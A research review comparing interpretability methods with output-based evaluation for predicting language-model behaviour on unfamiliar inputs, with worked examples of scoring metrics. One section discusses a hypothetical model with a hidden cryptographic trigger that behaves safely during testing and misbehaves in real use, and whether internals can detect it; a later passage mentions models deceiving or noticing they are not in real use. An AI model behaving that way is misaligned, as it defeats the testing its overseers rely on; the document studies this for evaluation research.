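# Do internal mechanisms predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs better than its outputs do?

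## What is being compared, and how a comparison is set up

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how a neural network computes its answers. Most of this work tries to explain the internal steps of a network that already does some task well. Several groups now argue that someone who knows these steps can also predict what the network will do on inputs unlike those in its training and test data, and can do so better than someone who has only its test results. The rival approach, output-based evaluation, judges a model only from its answers or the probabilities it gives to them. Its most familiar form is benchmark accuracy, the share of right answers on a fixed set of questions.

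In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether an item's price lay between two given amounts. The model was right 96% of the time on plain questions in dollars. The researchers then changed details that don't affect the answer. Accuracy fell to 91% when they changed the currency format, such as by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and to 80% when they added typing errors. A shop that had tested only the dollar questions would have expected 96% accuracy and discovered the drop only after customers started using the model. Could it have found out sooner by looking inside the model, and could it have told which of the lira answers to distrust?

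Test results alone may not be enough to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models may behave identically while one computes its answers soundly and the other relies on a brittle shortcut. *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, a position paper, argues that two language models can assign almost the same probabilities to text, and so have the same test loss, yet behave very differently. But researchers usually find mechanisms on familiar inputs too, and a model may not keep using the same mechanism when the inputs change. Whether mechanisms predict behaviour better is therefore an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how researchers set up the comparison.

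### The basic terms, on the price question

The dollar questions are in-distribution (ID) inputs because they come from the same source as the data the researchers used to fit their predictors. The lira questions are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs because they differ from that source in a stated way, here the currency format. Other studies change the language, length or style. Elsewhere, "in-distribution" is defined relative to the model's own training data, so researchers have to state which definition they are using.

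A mechanism is a description of the internal steps by which a model turns an input into an output. The obvious candidate for the price question is to check whether the price is above the lower amount, check whether it is below the upper one, and answer yes if both hold. Whether a given model works this way depends on its activations, the numbers its internal units take while it processes an input. If the result of the upper check is encoded in those numbers, and changing it there changes the answer, that result is a causal variable.

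The standard test for this is activation patching, also called an interchange intervention. Suppose the limits are $5 and $10. The model should answer yes for an item at $7, which passes both checks, and no for an item at $12, which fails the upper one. Researchers run the model on both questions and, during the $12 run, replace the part of the activations thought to hold the upper check with the same part from the $7 run. If the answer changes from no to yes, that part does carry the check. Ablation is a cruder test that removes or neutralises a component to see what the model does without it. For example, researchers could replace the same part with its average over many questions, and a model that relied on it should then have trouble telling $12 from $7.

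A circuit is the subset of a network's units and connections that carries out a given task. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) studies 13 language models. For each model, it defines the circuit for sums written in digits (44 + 22) as the 1% of units with the highest estimated effect on the model's answers.

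Other tools read the activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations. For example, it might use the activations at the end of a price question to estimate whether the answer will be right. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature represents something a person can recognise. Lee and colleagues describe a set of SAEs for computer code in which some features correspond to regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text.

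The confidence score, the probability that a model gives to its own answer, is the basic tool for predicting from outputs whether that answer is right. If the model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9.

### What counts as unfamiliar

The textbook definition of distribution shift, given in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is any difference between the training and test distributions, p_train ≠ p_test. Read literally, this covers nearly everything, since no two sources of data match exactly. Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise the definition in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warning that people might believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution (OOD) data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They separate four kinds of data called OOD (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions)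 and ask authors to specify the shift they study.

A worse difficulty with language models is that outsiders seldom know p_train. Pretraining data often covers a considerable share of the internet, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that commercial vendors often do not disclose their sources, so it is hard to tell which inputs are familiar. Training also comes in stages, so *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines OOD relative to a stage. An input x is OOD for stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if its probability falls below some threshold τ_k. A coding instruction in an odd format may be familiar from pretraining but unfamiliar from the later stage in which the model learned to follow instructions. If the model then fails, it has failed to follow instructions,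 and more knowledge would not fix that.

Images give the clearest example of how badly a supposedly unfamiliar test can mislead. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, had looked robust on sketches and paintings, which researchers treated as unlike its training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, built a classifier to separate natural images from such renditions and ran it over about 200 million web images of the kind CLIP learns from. At least 7.9% were renditions, some 16 million pictures, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet, the older collection used to train earlier models. When they trained CLIP on 57 million images, all of them natural, it did noticeably worse on renditions. Earlier work had removed near-duplicates of the test pictures and found that CLIP still did well, but that left millions of other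 renditions in the training set.

The same problem may affect any language benchmark. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) observes that if pretraining already covered the test material, a fall in score measures the distance from training and pretraining data combined. The absence of a fall may then mean very little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goals, the form of the interaction or the hidden assumptions change.

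Most studies avoid the problem by taking the data on which they found the mechanism as their reference, and calling inputs that differ from it in a stated way OOD. For Huang and colleagues, the reference is a set of prompts filled with values that are frequent in pretraining corpora. For de Varda and colleagues, it is arithmetic in digits, and the OOD inputs are the same sums written in English, Spanish and Italian words, none of which can be wholly new to a model trained on web text. This convention is reasonable, but it means a positive result shows only that the predictor worked under the particular shift tested. It also lets researchers choose the shift. Huang and colleagues deliberately kept alterations that noticeably lowered accuracy, which makes sense when a study needs errors to predict, but such alterations are not a random sample of what users will send.

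### Three targets

People who say that internals predict behaviour may mean different things by "behaviour". Huang and colleagues, for example, try to predict whether a single answer is right, for one model at a time.

Some studies predict how accurate a whole model will be on a new kind of input. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) ranks 48 image classifiers by predicted accuracy. De Varda and colleagues study single answers too, but they also predict which of their 13 models will be most accurate on sums written in words. The more a model's circuit for English sums overlapped with its circuit for digits, the more accurate it was in English (a correlation of 0.75). In Italian the correlation was 0.47, which is compatible with chance in a sample of only 13 models. Nearly all studies of whole models have this weakness, because language models are much harder to produce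 in large numbers than test questions.

The remaining target is the rule or disposition that a model will follow. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to judge strings of parentheses, on data that fitted two rules equally well. One rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The other also requires proper nesting, so that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. The string ")(" passes the first rule but fails the second, and the training data contained no such strings. If a model applies its rule consistently, anyone who knows the rule can predict how the model will judge every such string. In a chat model, the counterpart would be a disposition, such as a tendency to back down when the user objects.

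A method can predict one target well and another poorly. It might correctly predict that the price model will get 91% of lira questions right without indicating which 9% it will get wrong. A score can also rank one model's answers well, placing those more likely to be right above those less likely to be, without indicating how many are right.

### What a predictor may see

Predictors also differ in what information they can use, and this matters at least as much as whether they use the model's internals. The table lists the access that some of them need. Counterfactual simulation, from Huang and colleagues, checks whether causal variables found on familiar inputs still produce the model's answer on a new input. Circuit loading, from de Varda and colleagues, measures how strongly a single problem in words engages the circuit for digits.

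| Predictor | Weights and activations | Familiar inputs | New inputs, without labels | Model's outputs on the new inputs | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy on familiar inputs | no | yes | no | no | right answers to the familiar inputs |
| Attention patterns (Li and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | no | rules that other, similar models turned out to follow |
| Circuit Alignment Score (*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*) | yes | yes, from several sampled domains | no | no | none from the target domain |
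| Confidence score (Huang and colleagues) | no | only to choose settings | yes | yes | only to choose settings |
| Probe for correctness (Huang and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | sometimes | right and wrong answers on familiar inputs |
| Counterfactual simulation (Huang and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | yes | familiar answers known to be right |
| Circuit loading (de Varda and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |

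Nobody in the table has labels for the new inputs. Whoever has enough of those can simply measure the accuracy.

The columns for new inputs mark the difference between a forecast and a check. Lee and colleagues point out that "prediction" in machine learning usually means no more than a model's output for a given input, whereas in science it means a testable expectation about what will happen under stated conditions. Confidence scores, probes and counterfactual simulation all require the model to process the new question first. By then the answer exists, or is a few steps of computation away. What these methods deliver is a check on that one answer. A check has its uses: the shop could hold back doubtful replies and pass them to a person. But it could not have warned the shop before opening day that lira signs would cause trouble, because nobody had yet typed one. (Had someone thought of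 lira signs, the shop could have written some lira questions and tested them in the ordinary way.)

The attention patterns of Li and colleagues can forecast behaviour on new strings, because the researchers observe them on familiar strings only. An attention head is a component that determines how much the model draws on each earlier position in its input, and certain heads are associated with the nesting rule. But to confirm that link, Li and colleagues needed a population of similar models whose judgements on the new strings they could look up, and no one has 270 versions of a large commercial model that each behave differently. The circuit measures of de Varda and colleagues require the new problems and the model's answers to them, but not the correct answers. They therefore save the work of labelling, but cannot give a forecast before the model has answered.

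### Two scores, worked through

For single answers the usual score is the AUC-ROC, the chance that a predictor scores a random correct case above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Take four answers, of which A and B are right and C and D are wrong, and suppose a predictor gives them these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Predictor's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 |
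| B | yes | 0.6 |
| C | no | 0.7 |
| D | no | 0.2 |

Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives four pairs. A scores higher than both C and D, while B scores higher than D but lower than C. The right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. A tie would count as half. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would leave the AUC-ROC unchanged.

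For the same reason, AUC-ROC doesn't account for how common errors are, which can make a predictor look more useful than it is. Huang and colleagues test on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On 50 wrong and 50 right answers, a predictor that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones would raise 40 correct flags and 10 false ones. On lira questions, where 9 answers in a hundred are wrong, the same predictor would raise about 7 correct flags and 18 false ones. Nearly three in four of its flags would then be false, with the same AUC-ROC.

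For whole models the natural score is a rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a predictor orders four models like this:

| Model | Predicted rank | Actual rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
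| W | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so the coefficient is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, and 4 of those give 0.8 or better, so random guessing would do as well one time in six. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the models are, so all four might lie within a single percentage point of one another.

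### What makes a comparison fair

Some researchers fit a predictor on one model's familiar inputs and test it on altered inputs. Others train many models and relate their internals to their later behaviour. Researchers may also locate the circuits a model uses for two kinds of input and test whether overlap between them is associated with accuracy. Some repeat a patching or ablation experiment on unfamiliar inputs to see whether the mechanism still plays the same role. Others use the internals to predict a specific failure, then construct an input that should cause it. Li and colleagues cite an example by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who inspected attention patterns, proposed a specific way a model could fail, and built a visual illusion to match.

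In any of these designs, the internal method can win for reasons that have little to do with looking inside the model, such as having more information to work with. Counterfactual simulation, for example, starts from a causal model of the task that researchers worked out beforehand, while a confidence score does not. If the internal method is trained on a thousand labelled answers to familiar questions, the output-based method should be tuned on the same thousand. Where new inputs are easy to label, the output-based method should also get a few of those labels. A hundred labelled lira questions would be enough to estimate the model's accuracy to within about six percentage points, and a method for predicting whole-model accuracy should do better than that before anyone puts work into finding circuits.

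A method can also gain an unfair advantage by using more compute. For an answer that takes N steps to write out, Huang and colleagues count N runs of the network for a confidence score and N times K for counterfactual simulation, where K is the number of familiar questions into which it patches the new question's activations. With the same compute, the model could generate K separate answers to the new question, and how often those answers agree is itself a signal that relies only on outputs.

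The result also depends on the baseline, and small changes to a confidence score can make it much stronger or weaker. On a lengthened version of one instruction-following task, Huang and colleagues got an AUC-ROC of 0.63 when they computed confidence over the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reply, and 0.93 when they used only the tokens that held the answer. With rephrased prompts for the same task, the order reversed, with 0.74 for the first few tokens and 0.49, no better than guessing, for the answer tokens. Choosing the weaker score as the baseline would make an internal measure look better by comparison. Sometimes the main baselines are internal measures too. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* reports a rank correlation of 0.88 for its circuit score and 0.58 for the best of three older measures, but those three also compare activations.

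The most informative test is whether internals improve the prediction once the outputs are known. A language model computes its output probabilities from its last layer of activations, so the internals contain all the information in the outputs, and a probe with a high AUC-ROC may only be reconstructing the confidence score. Putting both kinds of predictor into one regression addresses this problem. De Varda and colleagues did so for Llama-3.1-8B, using circuit loading, two probes and two measures of confidence, and estimated how much of the variation in correctness was attributable to each. Li and colleagues ran a related check, controlling for training settings such as the number of layers, and found that attention patterns still improved the prediction. Accuracy on familiar strings was a weak baseline in their case, since every model scored at least 99%. The exact probabilities that the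 models gave on those strings would have been a stronger one.

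## Arguments from theory for and against looking inside

The case for looking inside a model starts with the point, noted earlier, that models with the same test score may behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similar error on held-out data from the training source. Training returns one of these models, and the test score doesn't show which. Philosophers of science use the term underdetermination for the general problem of several hypotheses fitting the evidence equally well.

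The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everybody can still catch the disease, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. If infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, β could be 0.3 with D at 10 days, or 0.7 with D at 2 days. The two epidemics look the same early on, but the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with less than 5%. In their simulations, which pair the fitting procedure found depended on the value of D it started from. Anyone who can read β and D off the fitted model knows which forecast it will make, and the hope is that looking inside a neural network will allow something similar.

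The same researchers also found this problem in real genetic data, from which they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure. Many genetic variants occur together so often that one can stand in for another, and each predictor used a different selection of stand-ins. The predictors all did about equally well on British test subjects, but their results varied far more on other subjects. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. The researchers also derived the effect mathematically for a simple type of network. A small shift in the inputs, tailored to one network, tripled that network's error but barely affected another network with the same test error.

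Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. If surgeons draw ink marks around suspicious moles, any model trained on the photographs will tend to rely on the ink, so a failure in one model suggests that the others may fail in the same way. With underspecification, two models that differ only in the random seed used for training may fail on different inputs. However, D'Amour and colleagues propose evaluating models with more tests, on inputs designed to probe the behaviour that matters. Their results show that scores on familiar inputs are not enough, but leave open whether outputs on a wider range of inputs would be.

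### A condition that tests rarely meet

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, tries to prove the stronger claim. Suppose a model contains a hidden switch. While the switch is off, the model answers exactly as a safe model would, and when some condition in the input turns it on, the model misbehaves. The condition occurs in a fraction ε of test inputs and a larger fraction δ of real ones. L is the gap in average loss (harm on a scale from 0 to 1) between inputs that turn the switch on and inputs that don't. A tester draws m test inputs at random, sees only the outputs, and has to estimate the average loss in real use. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe, is no smaller than

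(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The last factor is the probability that none of the m tests turns the switch on. When that happens the two models produce identical results, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both, although their true losses differ by at least δL. Splitting the difference would leave an error of δL/2 on each. (The proof settles for a quarter, which is looser than it needs to be.)

Suppose a condition has a probability of 0.00001 of arising in each test. The chance that 10,000 tests all miss it is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. If the same condition arises in 1% of real use and always causes a failure, a model that probably passed every test will fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. The theorem then gives an expected error of at least 0.0023, when the true loss is either 0 or 0.01. The tester would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least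 once.

This is hard to dispute for random testing. One of Srivastava's illustrations is a car tested almost entirely in dry weather and sold to someone who drives in snow. But a tester who thinks of snow will test in it, and then the bound no longer applies. Srivastava has a second theorem for testers who choose their own inputs, with the bound (εL/4)(1 − mε). It contains ε where the first bound contains δ, and with the numbers above it comes to about 0.000002, which is a thousand times smaller than the first and too small to matter in practice. It is so small because the proof has to scatter the triggering inputs at random so that no choice of tests can find them, and scattered inputs turn up no more often in real use than in tests.

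Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a trigger that testers can't find but users meet all the time. The environment in which the model runs holds a secret key for producing triggering inputs, and the tester doesn't have it. An attacker might arrange this, but it's less clear why ordinary training would. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models contain such switches. The main theorems also assume that the model's behaviour reveals nothing about the switch while it is off, whereas a real model might behave slightly oddly near the triggering condition and so alert a careful tester.

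### Do the internals fill the gap?

Looking inside may not reveal a condition that testing missed, because the search for mechanisms usually relies on familiar inputs too. If none of 10,000 inputs turns the switch on, the parts of the network that cause the misbehaviour may have the same value on all of them. Ablating such a part by substituting its average value, or patching in its value from another of these inputs, would then change nothing. A search for the circuit would leave the part out, and the resulting circuit could still match the model's answers on every input tried. This search has the same 90% chance of missing the condition as the tests do.

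Underspecification can also affect a model's internal parts, because familiar inputs may fit more than one account of what an active part represents. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where a doctor must be either masculine or feminine. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron causes the model to choose the masculine article "el", and every training sentence fits both the reading that it represents "doctor" and the reading that it represents "male". These readings lead to opposite predictions for a sentence about a female doctor, since a "doctor" neuron would fire and cause the model to choose "el", while a "male" neuron would not.

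Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, then accepting either case. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions and found perfect implementations of both in the same network, each in several places. When they searched for circuits first, they found many that computed XOR perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each.

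This may matter less for forecasting than it seems, because XOR has only four possible inputs and all correct algorithms for it agree on all four. Rival explanations are a problem when they disagree about inputs that nobody has checked, as in the translation example. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic position on which explanations need only predict behaviour or allow people to control it. Interpretability researchers are divided over how much understanding to aim for. According to *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda argues for judging partial understanding by its results on real models, while Leo Gao favours a long-term search for circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, expecting that deeper understanding will carry over when models change. The XOR results make Gao's expectation look less likely to hold.

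A model's weights determine its answer to every possible input. A complete list of its answers would give the same information about its behaviour, but nobody could compile one for a language model. In principle, then, the advantage of having the weights is that someone might recognise a switch in the network without first finding an input that turns it on. No theorem guarantees that this will work. Srivastava argues that a switch built from cryptography would leave no structured trace in the weights and form no cluster in the activations, so the constructions that defeat black-box testing also defeat several internal methods.

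Srivastava does prove a positive result for internal access, but it requires much more than the weights. It assumes a sample of inputs from real use and a probe that detects, with known error rates, whether the switch is on. Suppose the probe fires on 90% of inputs that turn the switch on and on 10% of those that don't. If the switch is on for 1% of real inputs, the probe will fire on 10.8% of them, and one can recover the 1% from that figure and the two error rates. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 11% in real use, the probe will fire on 11.8% of inputs, and the same calculation will give 2.2%, more than double the true rate. Measuring the error rates would also require examples with the switch on, which the testers lacked.

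The result also requires a lot of data. For a probe this good, Srivastava's formula gives a requirement of about 1.5 million inputs from real use, and as many test inputs, to estimate the loss to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If people can score the model's outputs on real inputs, a plain average over about 18,000 of them gives the same guarantee, so the probe helps only where such scoring is difficult. The proof also has an algebra error, a missing factor in the last line of the step that estimates the losses, so the 1.5 million figure is a rough guide at best.

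### Why not just run the model?

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay from 2022, raises a different objection, that looking inside a model offers no shortcut to predicting its behaviour. It relies on computational irreducibility, an idea ecologists have applied to ecosystems. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between, but no simplified model can do this for an irreducible system, which has to be run to learn its future state. The essay argues that an advanced AI in a complicated environment will probably be irreducible, so the most efficient way to predict its behaviour is to run it in that exact environment. Coarse predictions may still be possible, much as an ecologist can forecast the rough mix of species in a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. As a cautionary example,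 the essay cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the neurons up, which it considers a failure.

Three replies posted beneath the essay are at least as good as the essay itself. One commenter, Erik, said that coarse predictions may be enough for safety. Nobody can predict the moves of the game-playing program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Researchers might similarly find a computation that seems to check whether the model is still in training, change its result, and see the model's behaviour change completely. Erik called this scenario unrealistically optimistic but saw nothing in the argument that ruled it out. Another commenter, Beth, said that the argument "proves much too much", since people predict one another quite well from goals and habits. A third reply was that predictability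 is a matter of degree. Predictions extrapolate well in chemistry but badly in ecology, and it's hard to know in advance which one interpretability will resemble.

Others rejected the comparison with the brain because researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural network, repeat an experiment on an identical copy, and change any component exactly. The essay's author accepted much of this, including Beth's point, but held to the narrower claim that any method for reading intentions from internal data depends on assumptions fitted to the environments researchers have tried. The author also held that even complete knowledge of the internals won't help much if researchers don't know what environment the model will meet.

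That narrower claim is the better one, and it applies equally to running the model. Running the model is the easiest way to get its answer to a price question in lira, but it requires having the question. Srivastava's tester is in trouble because the only environment available for testing isn't the real one, so advice to run the model in the exact environment doesn't help. Running it there may also be dangerous. Erik asked how anyone could show by experiment that a model is deceptive without giving it a chance to act on the deception. In the same discussion, the essay's author recommended secure facilities for experiments on advanced AI. These would limit the damage, but the model might still detect that it wasn't in real use.

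### Tying mechanisms to behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object to using internal methods to explain AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire, a goal Chalmers (2025) recommends in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Friedman and Duede consider current methods "too fragile" for this. For example, they cite a probe that learned to detect truth from affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones, although later work partly solved this problem.

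Friedman and Duede's main worry is that a probe's result can have rival explanations. A lawyer may accept during a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. Philosophers say that belief responds to evidence, while acceptance also shifts with the practical stakes. A probe that reads "true" from a model's activations could be detecting either state, but the two states lead to different predictions about what the model will do when the stakes change. Researchers have to vary the stakes and watch the model's behaviour to tell them apart. Friedman and Duede therefore want what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail, across different prompts, tools and conversation lengths. They mention an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which language models changed both their stated beliefs and their choices after further reading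 and conversation. The experiment required no access to the models' internals.

This is a strong argument against assuming that a probe detects what its label says, but a weaker one for relying on behaviour alone. Friedman and Duede concede that behaviour in one context need not hold in another, which is why people began looking inside models. They call the resulting slow, case-by-case progress a virtue, given the stakes, and accept that mechanistic work is still worth pursuing. Their examples also concern beliefs, desires and intentions, and claims about these are much harder to make precise than a claim about which units add two numbers.

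Lee and colleagues, who are friendlier to interpretability, end up asking for something similar. They argue that an interpretation can count as an evaluation of a model only if it meets three conditions. It must be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, so that the same mechanism turns up in repeated runs and survives small changes to the input. And it must be predictive, stating what should happen under conditions that the researchers haven't yet observed. They judge four families of methods as follows, where concept bottleneck models are networks that base their answers on concepts labelled by experts:

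| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

None of them meets all three conditions. Sparse autoencoders get a low mark partly because their features depend on the text used to find them. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a feature linked to refusing requests was found on chat-formatted text but didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

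The third condition is the most helpful for distinguishing a useful mechanism from a plausible story. Both readings of the translation neuron could satisfy the first two, and we can decide between them only by testing their different predictions about female doctors. Such a test requires running the model on a new input, so mechanistic claims still need behavioural testing. They can reduce the amount of testing needed if a few well-chosen tests confirm a mechanism that applies to many untried inputs. The table reports the judgement of Lee and colleagues rather than experimental results, and they may have judged attention too harshly. The attention patterns that Li and colleagues measured in their 270 small models did improve forecasts on new strings, and a pattern might do that without causing the behaviour.

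## What can be predicted from outputs alone

Srivastava's tester sees only a model's outputs on randomly chosen tests. In practice, people who rely on outputs often know more, such as the probability the model gave to each answer, how these probabilities change on new inputs, and how other models did on the same inputs. Several methods use this information to make predictions, and looking inside a model is worthwhile only if it predicts better than the best of these methods.

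### Scoring a single answer

A model that chooses among possible outputs first computes a number for each, called a logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. The probability of the output the model chooses is its confidence score. If "yes" has a logit of 2 and "no" a logit of 0, a "yes" answer has a confidence score of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%.

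Confidence scores are often too high. Temperature scaling corrects them by dividing every logit by the same number, the temperature T. Researchers choose T so that the probabilities fit the right answers on labelled familiar inputs. With T = 2, the logits above become 1 and 0, and confidence in "yes" falls to 73%. The model's answer doesn't change because the same logit is still the largest. When there are only two possible answers, the order of the confidence scores doesn't change either, so scaling has no effect on the AUC-ROC. It can improve an estimate of how many yes-or-no answers are right, but it can't help identify which ones. Even that estimate may be wrong on new inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) warn in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that a temperature chosen on familiar data seldom gives accurate probabilities on data from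 a new source.

Entropy, −Σp ln p, measures how spread out the probabilities are. If a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 60%, its confidence score is 0.6 however the remaining 40% is divided between two other options. The entropy is 0.67 if one of them gets all of it and 0.95 if they share it equally.

Both scores are harder to use on long answers, because a model can word the same answer in many ways and each exact wording has a low probability. One solution is to sample several answers from the model, choosing words at random according to their probabilities, and count how many reach the same conclusion. If 7 out of 10 answers conclude that a price is within the limits, the score is 0.7. This combines all the wordings and lines of reasoning that lead to the same conclusion. But ten samples take ten times as much computation as a single answer and give only a rough estimate.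 If a model reaches a conclusion 70% of the time in the long run, there is about a 15% chance that it will do so in five or fewer of ten samples.

All of these scores measure how confident the model is in an answer, so they fail when it is confident in a wrong one. A model that consistently misreads prices in lira might give the same wrong answer in all ten samples, each time with high probability. Its scores would look just like those of a model that reliably answered correctly. Methods based on causal variables would help most in predicting mistakes like these.

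### From confidence to accuracy

A model's confidence can also help predict its accuracy on a new kind of input. Averaging its confidence over the new inputs gives an estimate, but overconfidence makes that estimate too high. On ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage, Garg and colleagues found that average confidence differed from the true accuracy by about 25 percentage points, or by 8.5 points after temperature scaling.

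Average thresholded confidence predicts a model's accuracy on new inputs from its confidence scores, and can work even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If a model is right on 80% of familiar inputs, the threshold is set so that 20% of its confidence scores on those inputs fall below it, say at 0.7. The model is then run on the new inputs, which need no labels. If 35% of the new scores fall below 0.7, the predicted accuracy is 65%. The method also works with entropy, in which case the threshold separates the 20% of familiar inputs with the most spread-out predicted probabilities from the rest.

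The method can predict a model's accuracy well even when its score is bad at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some of the 20% of familiar answers below the threshold may be right, as long as equally many wrong answers are above it and the two groups stay equal in size on the new inputs. If the model gets 35% of the new inputs wrong but is confident on most of those, so that only 20% of its scores fall below the threshold, the method will still predict 80% accuracy when the true figure is 65%.

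The table gives average errors in percentage points, after temperature scaling. Disagreement, a rival method, trains the same network twice with different random seeds and estimates the error rate as the share of new inputs on which the two copies differ.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
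| ImageNet, damaged photographs | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholding did best in every row. Temperature scaling usually helped, but it raised thresholding's error on damaged photographs from 2.6 to 4.9 points. All three methods did worst on new subtypes, such as breeds of animal that were missing from the training data for their category. The two rows on text come from DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, so they are weak evidence about current chat models.

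Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data can work for every shift. For example, a simple rule might diagnose flu whenever a patient has a fever. Half of a clinic's patients have flu. Of those with flu, 90% have a fever, compared with 30% of the others, so the rule is right 80% of the time. Later, the share of patients with a fever rises from 60% to 78%. The unlabelled data show only this rise, so they can't distinguish between two possible causes. There might be an epidemic, with 80% of patients now having flu and flu causing fever as often as before. The rule would then be right 86% of the time. Or perhaps local doctors have started sending in more patients with fevers, and the chance of flu for a patient with or without a fever hasn't changed. In that case the rule would be right only 78% of the time.

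Looking inside the predictor wouldn't help here, because we already know exactly how the fever rule works and the missing information is about the patients. Price questions don't have this problem because the right answer follows from the question itself.

### Accuracy and agreement on the line

A model's accuracy on familiar data may be a good guide to its accuracy on new data, if we know how other models did on both. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted one accuracy against the other. Many of the models learned to sort small pictures into ten categories using a dataset called CIFAR-10, and were then tested on CIFAR-10.2, which other researchers had built later by much the same procedure. The plots used the probit function, which converts each accuracy to the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that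 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, a straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the results for 1,060 models.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives this line a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287. A model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a probit of 1.645, so the line predicts a probit of 0.768 × 1.645 − 0.287 = 0.976 on CIFAR-10.2, or an accuracy of about 84%. For a model with 90% accuracy, it predicts about 76%. Simple methods such as logistic regression fell on the same line as large neural networks, and training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the line but not off it. The line can therefore forecast a new model's accuracy before that model processes any of the new pictures, but someone must first label those pictures and test other models on them to find the line.

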